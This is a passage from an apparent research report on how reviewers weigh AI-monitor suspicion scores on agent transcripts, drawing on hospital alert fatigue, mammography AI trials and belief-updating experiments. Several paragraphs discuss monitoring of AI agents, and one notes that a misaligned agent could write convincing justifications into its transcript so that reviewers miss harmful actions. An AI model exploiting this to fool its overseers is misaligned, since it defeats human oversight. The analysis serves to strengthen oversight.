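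Without data on beliefs or outcomes, researchers have often attributed high override rates to "alert fatigue", which few of them define. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews published up to 2024 and found only one that specified how to measure alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts, which is a possible cause of fatigue rather than a measure of it. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

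Ray and colleagues argue that the mix of overrides can help distinguish fatigue from poor judgement. A tired doctor would dismiss all types of alert at similar rates. The outpatient prescribers described earlier overrode 85% of alerts that suggested a cheaper or preferred drug but 29% of alerts about duplicates, so they were still telling types of alert apart. They may instead have misjudged how serious drug interactions are. If so, clearer warnings about severity could help more than reducing the number of alerts, which might also remove some true ones.

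Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. Nobody has yet validated this measure. It improves on the override rate, which makes a doctor who correctly dismisses a hundred useless alerts appear fatigued.

The measure can be misleading when most alerts are false. If every needless escalation counts as inappropriate, an exhausted reviewer who dismisses all 109 flags in the earlier example responds appropriately to 92% of them, while the careful reviewer, who escalates 32, responds appropriately to 77%.

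A company could avoid that by calculating the rate for bad transcripts alone, but it would need a lot of them. If the share that a reviewer escalates fell from 90% to 70%, the company would need about 60 bad transcripts from before the fall and 60 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A reviewer who reads 50 flags a week, 8% of them bad, sees four bad ones a week, so each period would have to last about 15 weeks. The company would also have to know which transcripts were bad, including the ones the reviewer had dismissed.

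A measure based on decline would also miss people who distrusted the alerts from the start. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one interviewee said that the hospital's alerts weren't effective and staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved".

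## Screening trials in which only the AI is suspicious

Breast screening programmes usually learn whether a suspicion was right, at least for the women whom doctors examine further, while studies of hospital alerts mostly lack that information. Screening also resembles the review of flagged transcripts more closely than prescribing does. Nearly all the women are healthy, an AI gives each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) a suspicion score, and a radiologist who sees nothing wrong must decide whether to act on the score. Acting usually means recalling the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. Like an investigation at an AI company, a recall takes up specialists' time and usually finds nothing, but missing a cancer can be far worse.

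### Flags that no radiologist shared

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report a trial called ScreenTrustCAD at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without knowing the others' conclusions. If any of the three found something suspicious, two radiologists, not necessarily the same ones, met to decide whether to recall the woman. This panel could see the AI's score and its outline of each suspicious spot.

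The trial found cancer in 0.5% of the women. The AI flagged 5.7% of them, and about 8% of its flags led to a cancer diagnosis, the same positive predictive value as in the earlier monitoring example. But a radiologist had also flagged many of those women. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) separates the flags by source.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 women flagged |
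|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34% | 283 |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman when only one radiologist had flagged her as when only the AI had. But it recalled about 29 women for each cancer it found in the radiologist-only group, and fewer than five for each cancer it found in the AI-only group.

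Some of those extra cancers may have mattered less, because screening also finds early cancers that haven't invaded the surrounding tissue, and some of these never would. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of the women recalled after an AI flag had invasive cancer, compared with 3.07% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag. This gap is smaller but still fourfold. The AI also marked the tumour's location correctly in all 19 cancers that it alone had flagged, which suggests that it wasn't right by luck.

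When one radiologist was suspicious, the panel also put more weight on a second radiologist's agreement than on the AI's. It recalled 57% of women if another radiologist agreed and 39% if the AI agreed, although about seven times as many cancers were found per flag when the AI agreed. Undetected cancers are unlikely to explain that difference in cancers found. For them to do so, nearly one in five of the 269 women whom two radiologists flagged but the panel didn't recall would have needed to have cancer. Among the women flagged by two radiologists whom the panel did recall, only one in 40 had it.

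The recall figures are consistent with the panel demanding more evidence from the AI than from a colleague, but they don't prove it, because they are averages. A panel that applied the same standard to both could have produced them if the AI's flags were easier to sort. Suppose the panel recalled every woman whose chance of cancer was above 2%, no matter who had flagged her. Suppose also that the women flagged only by the AI were 86 with a 22% chance and 1,800 with almost none, and that those flagged only by a radiologist were 263 with a 3.4% chance and 1,595 with almost none. The panel's decisions would then have produced the first two rows of the table.

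Dembrower and colleagues instead think that the panel leaned towards dismissing the AI's lone flags because it knew that two colleagues had already found nothing suspicious. Two clean readings are evidence, and a panel should take them into account. But the panel members then looked at the same images, and a tumour too faint for the first two radiologists to see was probably faint for the next two as well. Counting all four opinions as independent evidence would make the AI's flag look weaker than it was.

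### The 1,800 women nobody recalled

The panel did not recall 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. Whether it discounted the AI too much depends on how many of them had cancer, which is unknown because they had no biopsies. If their cancer rate matched the overall screening rate of 0.5%, about nine had cancer, and dismissing the flags would look sensible. If it matched the 3.4% rate among women recalled on one radiologist's suspicion, about 61 had cancer, and the panel dismissed a group at the same risk as one it chose to examine.

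A related trial suggests that such women can be at high risk. *Forskningsrapport Fredrik Strand 2026* (Strand, 2026) describes women whose mammograms had passed screening but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. MRI scans of some of these women found 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations. At that rate, there would be about 115 cancers among the 1,800. However, MRI can detect tumours that don't show on a mammogram, so a panel looking at mammograms might have missed many of them even if it took the AI's scores seriously.

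Some of the missed cases will later be diagnosed as interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, also includes cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Dembrower and colleagues plan to look for interval cancers that a radiologist or the AI had flagged and the panel then dismissed. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a study of old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service that used 39 months of follow-up to establish which women had cancer. An AI company could similarly return to dismissed transcripts after a few months, but only some kinds of misconduct would have become visible by then.

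### Alerts after a normal reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on Germany's PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The software scored each examination from 0 to 1 and had a "safety net" for roughly the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read the mammograms without seeing any alert. If they judged a woman normal but her score was above the safety-net threshold, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

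At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women. The safety net raised 2,233 alerts after a radiologist had seen nothing suspicious, and radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 (48%) of them. Further discussion among colleagues then led to 541 recalls. Of the women recalled, 204 had cancer, which is 9% of the alerts and 38% of the recalls.

Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be slightly too strong, since two radiologists read every examination and the other one might have flagged some of them. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they also found one more cancer per 1,000 women screened in the AI group than among women whose radiologists had not used the software (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). That would be about 260 extra cancers in a group this size, so the safety net could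 account for most of the gain.

The radiologists took longer over examinations that reached the safety-net threshold, spending a median of 99 seconds on them, compared with 30 seconds on those for which the AI gave no verdict. They still rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows whether those women had cancer. If between 1% and 9% did, the radiologists missed between about 12 and 104 chances to find a cancer.

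Radiologists in both countries recalled many women whose examinations the AI had rated normal. In PRAIM, the software labelled more than half of all examinations "normal", and radiologists who used it recalled 1,905 of those women. Of those recalled, 20 (about 1%) had cancer.

German radiologists acted on the AI's lone suspicions far more often than the Stockholm panel did. About 24% of safety-net alerts ended in a recall, compared with 4.6% of the AI's lone flags in Stockholm. One reason may be that the German alerts were stronger evidence of cancer, since the safety net covered only the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations, while the Stockholm AI flagged 5.7%. At least 9% of the German alerts concerned a woman with cancer, compared with at least 1% of the lone flags in Stockholm. The pattern also fits a third study, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early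 detection*, in which an AI picked out 7% to 11% of examinations for an extra review after two people had read them. About 2,600 flags led to 70 more recalls, or 2.7%, and those recalls found 24 more cancers.

These differences suggest that radiologists respond to the strength of a flag, since a fixed distrust of AI would have led them to dismiss strong and weak flags at similar rates. But the studies also differed in who made the decision. Each German radiologist was reconsidering their own judgement, often without knowing the other reader's, while the Stockholm panel knew that two people had already cleared the woman.

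Some German radiologists avoided the alerts. They read the examinations labelled "normal" in the AI software, then read the rest in their usual program, which didn't show the safety net alerts. They seem to have switched for practical reasons, such as a better zoom function and easier discussion with colleagues. A log of accepted and rejected alerts wouldn't show the switch.

### Measuring the weight on an AI's prediction

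An experiment with chest X-rays, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), recorded radiologists' probability estimates with and without an AI's opinion, which none of these screening studies did. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read past cases from Stanford's hospitals. They always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, also saw an AI's probabilities for various abnormalities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

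Most of the radiologists read a new set of cases in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case so that they would forget the AI's earlier prediction. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. Agarwal and colleagues judged all the answers against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test.

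The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their estimates towards them, but the estimates became no more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and reduced it when the AI gave a mid-range probability or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

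To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' updating with Bayes' rule, using the estimates of those who had read the same case with and without the AI. Their model, leaving out random error, is

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

Someone who updated perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1 and would use a likelihood ratio that accounted for what they had already seen in the X-ray. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own.

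Such a low weight has a large effect. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 5% chance of an abnormality, and the AI then provides independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 51%, but with the estimated weights it rises to only 14%. Under the costs in the earlier investigation example, a reviewer at 51% should escalate the case at once, while one at 14% should only investigate it.

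Open distrust of the AI doesn't seem to explain why the radiologists gave its individual predictions little weight. Before they began, they saw figures on its accuracy and 50 examples of its output. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

### When a modest score pushes the wrong way

If the radiologists had only underweighted the AI's prediction, they would still have done better with it than without it, though by less than Bayes' rule would allow. But they also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This error, a form of the double counting described in the theory section, made some of their estimates worse.

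A made-up case shows how this can reverse the meaning of a modest score. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist notices a shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 40%. The AI usually gives 60% for X-rays with a shadow like this one, but it gives this one 30%. That suggests the shadow is less worrying than most, so the radiologist should lower her estimate. Compared with the base rate of 10%, however, the AI's 30% looks like support, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, and a radiologist with the estimated weights would raise her estimate to about 50%.

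The data showed the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher estimates on average than radiologists who didn't, although correct updating would have lowered their estimates. In 22.5% of the assessments, the AI's prediction pointed one way on its own but should have moved the estimate the other way once combined with the radiologist's own evidence. Seeing the prediction made estimates less accurate in those cases. So the radiologists didn't ignore modest scores. A reviewer who has already noticed an odd permission change could make the same mistake by treating a score of 0.2 as confirmation, even though the monitor usually gives such changes 0.5.

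The exact weights may not carry over to monitoring. For this analysis, Agarwal and colleagues treated any probability below 5% as 5%, so the estimates do not cover anyone whose initial probability was one in a thousand. They also did not preregister how they would estimate the model or choose between its versions. The radiologists also varied widely around the average, and the AI improved the performance of 48% of them.

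### Wrong suggestions that readers followed

Other experiments have found readers relying on an AI too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had chosen themselves. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

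| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are much larger than a weight of 0.26 would suggest, but part of the difference comes from the measurements. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so it combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. A radiologist who moved by a single grade also counted as wrong, even if their opinion of the patient had changed only a little.

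The radiologists also had some reason to trust the system, because it was right on all of the first ten cases. It was right only 70% of the time after that, and a system with that accuracy would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time. The radiologists were mistaken to rely on it, but the researchers had arranged the early results to be misleading.

False reassurance from an AI can affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which the median reader detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time. A very low suspicion score might lead a reviewer to skim the part of the transcript that contains the problem.

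Experienced readers also seem less likely to be misled by false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% in the inexperienced group but stayed at 63% in the very experienced group. These figures are rough because each group had only three readers.

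An AI can also change someone's confidence without changing their decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. Those who changed the grade gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

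### Conditions for discounting and deferring

Readers may resist the AI partly because they have already formed an opinion, but that can't be the whole explanation. It fits the German radiologists who rejected half of their alerts, and the Dratsch experiment, in which the suggestion was there from the start. However, most of Agarwal's radiologists saw the prediction and the X-ray together, and they did no better with the AI than those who had read the X-ray alone first.

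The form of the AI's output may matter more. Radiologists in the Dratsch study received a finished grade in the same terms as their own answer, so they could adopt it directly, while those in the Agarwal study received a probability that they had to combine with their own view. In a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the Dratsch study, Dratsch suggests showing probabilities to reduce automation bias. Agarwal's results imply that radiologists could then rely on the AI too little instead of too much.

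The reader's skill and certainty also matter. Inexperienced readers followed wrong suggestions most often. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI's predictions improved the estimates of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident that nothing was wrong. When the Stockholm panel dismissed flags that only the AI had raised, the opinions of two colleagues supported its decision.

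If an experienced engineer reads the deployment-script transcript, thinks the change is reasonable and sees a score of 0.2, they are therefore more likely to discount the score than defer to it. A new reviewer who sees a written verdict of "unauthorised access" from a monitor on the same case might well defer. No study has varied all these conditions together, so these predictions are guesses based on experiments that differed in many ways.

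The setting can also change how readily people raise an alarm. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists flagged 34% of a set of mammograms during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Other radiologists flagged 59% of the same mammograms in a study where half the women had cancer. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how willing reviewers would be to act when nearly everything in their queue is innocent.

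### Tumours don't try to look harmless

An agent writes much of the transcript that its reviewer reads, and a misaligned one could include a plausible reason for everything it did, whereas a tumour doesn't change its appearance to suit the radiologist. This makes a second clean reading much less reassuring for transcripts than for mammograms. If each of two radiologists independently misses 30% of cancers, both will miss only 9%. But if 30% of harmful transcripts contain an explanation good enough to convince anyone who reads it, two reviewers will miss the same 30%. The Stockholm panel had fairly good reason to be reassured when two colleagues had seen nothing, but a panel of engineers would have less, especially if the monitor's suspicion came from something the agent's explanation left out.

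Radiologists also find out whether they were right about many of the women they recall, because a biopsy can show whether a growth is cancer. If they wrongly send a woman home, the cancer often becomes apparent within a few years. Investigators at an AI company can find out that the agent changed a permission setting, but they may not find out why. Anthropic took about six weeks to change its mind about what its models had believed during the security incidents, even though it had the full transcripts and could rerun the models. If nobody misuses the newly opened folder, a reviewer who dismissed the flag may never learn whether the agent had made an honest repair.

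## Experiments on weak evidence and prior belief

Nobody knows exactly what probability a doctor or radiologist should have reached in a given case, so psychologists and economists use artificial tasks in which Bayes' rule gives a single correct answer. People in these tasks mostly adjust their beliefs in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and the size of the error depends on how strong the evidence is. They adjust more than they would if priors usually dominated modest evidence.

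### Two urns and two weights

In the standard task, one urn holds 75 red balls and 25 blue ones, and another holds 25 red and 75 blue. The experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball and shows it to the participant, who states the probability that it came from the mostly red urn. A red ball is three times as likely to come from that urn, so its likelihood ratio is 3 and the correct answer is 75%.

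Researchers often analyse the answers with a regression that the economist David Grether used in 1980. It has the same form as the model of the chest X-ray readers described earlier:

log(final odds) = α × log(prior odds) + γ × log(likelihood ratio)

Here α is the weight a person puts on the prior and γ is the weight on the evidence. Bayes' rule sets both to 1. An α below 1 is called base-rate neglect. A γ below 1 is called underinference, which means treating evidence as weaker than it is, and a γ above 1 is called overinference. A reviewer who ignored the score and relied only on the prior would have a γ of 0.

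Someone who sees a red ball and answers 65% has a γ of 0.56. The prior plays no part in that calculation, because a coin toss gives prior odds of 1 to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. With unequal priors, one answer isn't enough to work out both weights. If the mostly red urn had only a 25% chance of being in use, the correct answer after a red ball would be 50%. A person who says 40% may have given the evidence too little weight (γ = 0.63) or the prior too much (α = 1.37). To tell these apart, researchers have to vary both the prior and the evidence, which they can't do with a log of dismissed flags.

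*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments on a task of this kind. People usually changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule prescribes, which psychologists call conservatism. This conservatism was about equally strong for all the priors tested, and it shrank as each piece of evidence became less informative. A reviewer who behaved like these participants would become more suspicious of a trusted agent after a score of 0.2, but not suspicious enough. Strong trust would rightly lower the reviewer's final estimate, but it wouldn't make the reviewer discount the score any further.

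Later experiments mostly had similar results. Benjamin (2018) reviews this literature in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* and calls underinference "by far the dominant direction of bias".

Some of this caution may be sensible outside the laboratory. *The importance of being conservative* points out that textbook calculations assume reliable and independent evidence, and that both assumptions often fail. Suppose 20% of bad transcripts and 1% of good ones normally get a monitor score of about 0.2, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. If a logging fault in one session in ten gives that score to 20% of both good and bad transcripts, the ratio falls to 6.9. A reviewer who suspected such faults would be right to respond to the score much less strongly than the monitor's official accuracy implies.

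### The engineers and the lawyers

Base-rate neglect has the opposite effect. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it famous in 1973 with an experiment in which participants read short descriptions of people and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. They told one group that the descriptions came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another group that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. For each description, the odds should have been more than five times as high in the first group. The two groups gave nearly the same answers, apparently because they were judging how much each person sounded like an engineer.

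Participants used the base rate correctly when they had no description. When they read a description that contained nothing relevant to either profession, they tended to put the probability at 50%. If reviewers do the same, an uninformative summary of a flagged session could be worse than no summary, because a reviewer who knew that misconduct was rare might read it and conclude that misconduct was as likely as not.

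A reviewer who neglected the base rate to this extent would be too suspicious of a trusted agent. With an α of 0.5, they would treat a prior of 1 in 10,000 as if it were about 1 in 100. The permission change looks like an unauthorised one, and they would judge it by that resemblance.

### Where the error changes direction

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that older experiments had not tested very weak evidence from a single draw. Benjamin's review covers 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers that used simple two-sided evidence like the coloured balls. Whenever participants in these conditions saw just one draw, at least 60% of the balls in the urn were the majority colour.

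The first of their experiments, in 2021, had 500 online participants and used two decks of cards. One deck contained more diamonds and the other more spades. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The majority suit made up anywhere from just over 50% to about 95% of a deck. The decks had awkward sizes, 337 or 1,665 cards, so that participants could tell which deck a card made more likely but had trouble calculating how much more likely. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of a $100 bonus.

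Nearly everyone adjusted their estimates in the right direction. For the weakest cards, they adjusted as if the evidence were more than twice as strong as it was, and for the strongest, as if it were about two thirds as strong, where strength is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Overreaction changed to underreaction when about 64% of a deck matched its majority suit, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. When both decks had the same composition, so that the card meant nothing, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, which shows that people weren't simply reacting to anything they saw.

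Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people know which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength. They therefore lean towards a middling strength, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. A simple curve fits the data:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The table converts this back into likelihood ratios.

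| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 1.2 | 1.27 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 7.6 |

A second experiment, with 500 new participants in 2024, varied the prior as well. The computer chose among two, three or four decks, so the deck in question had a prior probability of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The error changed direction at 68%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Participants gave the prior a weight of 0.98, close to the correct value of 1. They neglected it somewhat when the evidence was strong and not at all when it was weak.

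These participants used the prior much better than those in the engineer and lawyer study. One reason may be that they could count the decks on the screen, and playing cards have no descriptive details to distract from the prior. Transcripts are full of such details, so reviewers may do worse.

### Basketball fans, bettors and traders

Card-deck tasks are unlike judgement at work, so Augenblick and colleagues also tested 500 basketball fans. The fans read about a game between two unnamed teams and were told the true chance that each would win. They then revised that chance after each of four made or missed shots, repeating the task once for every quarter. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence about who will win, but one in the last two minutes can be strong evidence. An online calculator based on past games supplied the correct answers.

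Fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two thirds of it. On the fitted curve, fans switched from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, lower than with the cards. People can therefore underreact even to fairly weak evidence when the setting is complicated, and a transcript is more complicated than a basketball score.

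For real bets, nobody can calculate the correct probability at each moment, so the researchers used a test that doesn't need it. They compared two quantities, where p is the probability that a market price implies:

movement = the sum of (new p − old p)² over all changes

uncertainty reduction = starting p × (1 − starting p) − final p × (1 − final p)

If people follow Bayes' rule, belief movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average, since a person whose beliefs move a lot should also be learning a lot. A belief that goes from 10% to 13% and back has a movement of 0.0018 (the sum of the squared changes) and no uncertainty reduction. Thousands of such cases would suggest that people overreact to evidence, which a single case can't show.

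The data covered about 260,000 sporting events on the Betfair betting exchange and more than 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, and too little when the outcome was near. The switch came around the end of the third quarter in basketball betting, close to where it came for the fans, and about ten days before expiry for the options.

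This evidence is less direct than the experiments. A market price isn't one person's belief, and base-rate neglect can also produce too much movement. But an AI company could use the same test without knowing which transcripts were bad. It could ask reviewers for a probability before they see the score, after they see it and after they read the transcript. If their initial estimates were right on average, too much movement over many cases would indicate overreaction, and too little would indicate underreaction.

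### A modest score can be strong evidence

The deck results predict that reviewers will underreact to a score of 0.2 rather than overreact to it. Although 0.2 sounds weak, the theory section assumed that this score has a likelihood ratio of 20, which makes it as strong as the strongest card in the first deck experiment. The resulting probability of misconduct is low because misconduct is rare.

The next table applies several ways of updating to the reviewer whose prior was 1 in 10,000.

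| How the reviewer updates | Weight on the prior (α) | Likelihood ratio the reviewer acts on | Probability of misconduct after the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 1 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Like people in the first deck experiment | 1 | 7.6 | 0.08% |
| With severe base-rate neglect | 0.5 | 20 | 17% |
| By ignoring the score | 1 | 1 | 0.01% |

If a flag is worth opening only when the probability of misconduct is at least 0.1%, the reviewers in the second and last rows both leave it closed, although one raised their estimate of the odds of misconduct nearly eightfold and the other learned nothing. At a prior of 1 in 100, the deck results don't change what the reviewer should do, because 7% and 17% are both in the range for investigating in the earlier example.

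These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which participants guessed about cards and none had a prior below 1 in 4.

A score of 0.2 is sometimes weak evidence. For example, a repeat flag on the agent that repairs deployment scripts every night had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. People would treat it as about 1.27, which raises a probability of 0.01% to 0.013% when it should be 0.012%. Overinference of this size won't lead to many extra investigations unless the reviewer was already close to the threshold.

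The theory behind the deck results also assumes that people know which way the evidence points, which they may not with a monitor's score. As the theory section showed, a score of 20% can be evidence of guilt or of innocence, depending on how the developer calibrated the monitor. Augenblick and colleagues expect people who are unsure of the direction to lean towards not reacting. This would look much like a dominant prior, but the company could fix it by explaining what the score means.

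Reviewers' past experience with flags may also affect how they treat new ones. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* models people as starting with an expectation, based on experience, of how strong a piece of evidence will be, and adjusting it only partly for the features of the case in front of them. Under this model, reviewers who had spent months on worthless flags would start by assuming that the next one was worthless too, even if it came from a much better monitor.

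Participants in the deck experiments also reacted less to several cards than to a single card that was as informative as all of them combined, so reviewers may be slow to combine three weak flags. When participants could buy more cards, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A reviewer with the same habit might rerun the monitor several times when checking the access logs would settle the matter. The errors were larger in early rounds, which suggests that practice helps, at least when the task hardly changes between rounds.

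The wording of the question may also matter. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2021) gave people the same information and asked them either to draw an inference from it or to revise a forecast. People underreacted when inferring, but Augenblick and colleagues cite the work as evidence of overreaction in forecasting. A reviewer might therefore underestimate the probability that a particular permission change was misconduct, yet overestimate how often the agent will misbehave next month.

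### Base rates told and base rates learned

Base-rate neglect seems inconsistent with the hospital records. If doctors ignored how rarely alerts are right, they should accept too many of them, but they override about four in five warnings about drug interactions. This may be because doctors learn the base rate from experience, by dismissing alerts for years and rarely seeing any harm, whereas most experiments on judgement since the mid-1970s have given participants the relevant numbers in writing.

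Augenblick and colleagues also suggest that telling people their prior should be 80% may not have the same effect as experience that leads them to believe it. Their basketball study partly tests this, because fans received only the first probability in each quarter and then updated from their own previous answers. The fans gave those priors a weight of 0.98. However, their previous answers stayed on the screen, and no group had to build up a prior entirely from experience. The idea that people neglect a stated base rate but hold on to one they have learned is plausible and would reconcile the two sets of findings, but these experiments don't establish it.

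Learned base rates are also unreliable because people learn them from small samples. If 8% of flags point to real problems, a reviewer who has read 20 flags has a 19% chance of having seen no real problems. In a team of ten new reviewers, about two would see no evidence in their first 20 flags that the monitor catches anything. Telling them the true rate would help only if they gave it more weight than their own memory.

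Reviewers may therefore respond differently to the 0.2 score depending on whether they read the base rate or learned it from experience. A reviewer who has just read in a training manual that one transcript in 1,000 is bad may forget this once the transcript looks odd, while one who has closed hundreds of harmless flags on the same agent may hardly react to the oddity. A company could test this by giving some new reviewers the rate in writing, letting others discover it through a few hundred practice cases with known answers, and then showing both groups the same transcript.

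### Trust carried from one task to the next

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied the beliefs people form by watching an AI work. Their 240 participants used what seemed to be one AI system for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted its answers so that its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. In each of 30 trials, participants either accepted the AI's output or acted on their own.

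Participants updated their beliefs about the system's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose an engineer's trust in a coding agent is equivalent to having seen nine good results out of ten, and only five of the next ten are good. Bayes' rule lowers the expected success rate from 90% to 70%. An engineer who updated half as much would still expect 80%.

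Beliefs also carried over between tasks. For every ten points more confident participants were at the end of one task, they began the next three to four points more confident. Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to start afresh for each task. That seems too strict, because a model's abilities on different tasks have a common source, so someone who knew nothing else about the new task could reasonably use the old one as a guide. But carried-over trust can mislead a reviewer when the two tasks require different qualities. An agent that has repaired 500 scripts correctly has shown that it is competent, but has given much less evidence about whether it stays within its permissions when a repair is difficult.

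This may also help explain why outpatient prescribers overrode 78% of the kidney alerts, usually wrongly. Doctors who had learned from other kinds of alert that the software was unreliable might have distrusted the kidney alerts too. The hospital logs can't confirm this, since they don't record what doctors believed.

The Biswas experiment therefore predicts that a reviewer of a trusted model will start with confidence based on the model's other work and give it up too slowly. Overconfidence could slow them further. In an experiment by Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025), people updated less when they overestimated the accuracy of their own beliefs, and also when information was more costly to get. A long transcript takes time and effort to read, so a confident reviewer with a full queue may update less for both reasons.

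Distrust of one AI system can also spread to others. Biswas and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In another experiment, people who had watched an AI do harm became more distrustful of AI systems in general. This effect was stronger than the increase in distrust of humans among people who had watched a human do harm. After a well-publicised incident, reviewers might become too suspicious of an agent that had nothing to do with it.

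General personality seems to matter less than trust in the particular system. In the Biswas experiment, people who tended to trust automation began with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy. But *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, such traits poorly predicted how much people later relied on an AI's help. Choosing suspicious people as reviewers may therefore achieve less than managing what reviewers learn about each agent.

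### The same chatbot with three characters

These experiments dealt with beliefs about accuracy, but a reviewer of a trusted model also has beliefs about its motives. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) tested whether a short description can change beliefs about motives. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the researchers recruited 310 people to try a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. They told one group that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. The descriptions had nothing to do with how the chatbot worked. Within each group, half the participants talked to a system based on GPT-3 and half to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program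 from the 1960s.

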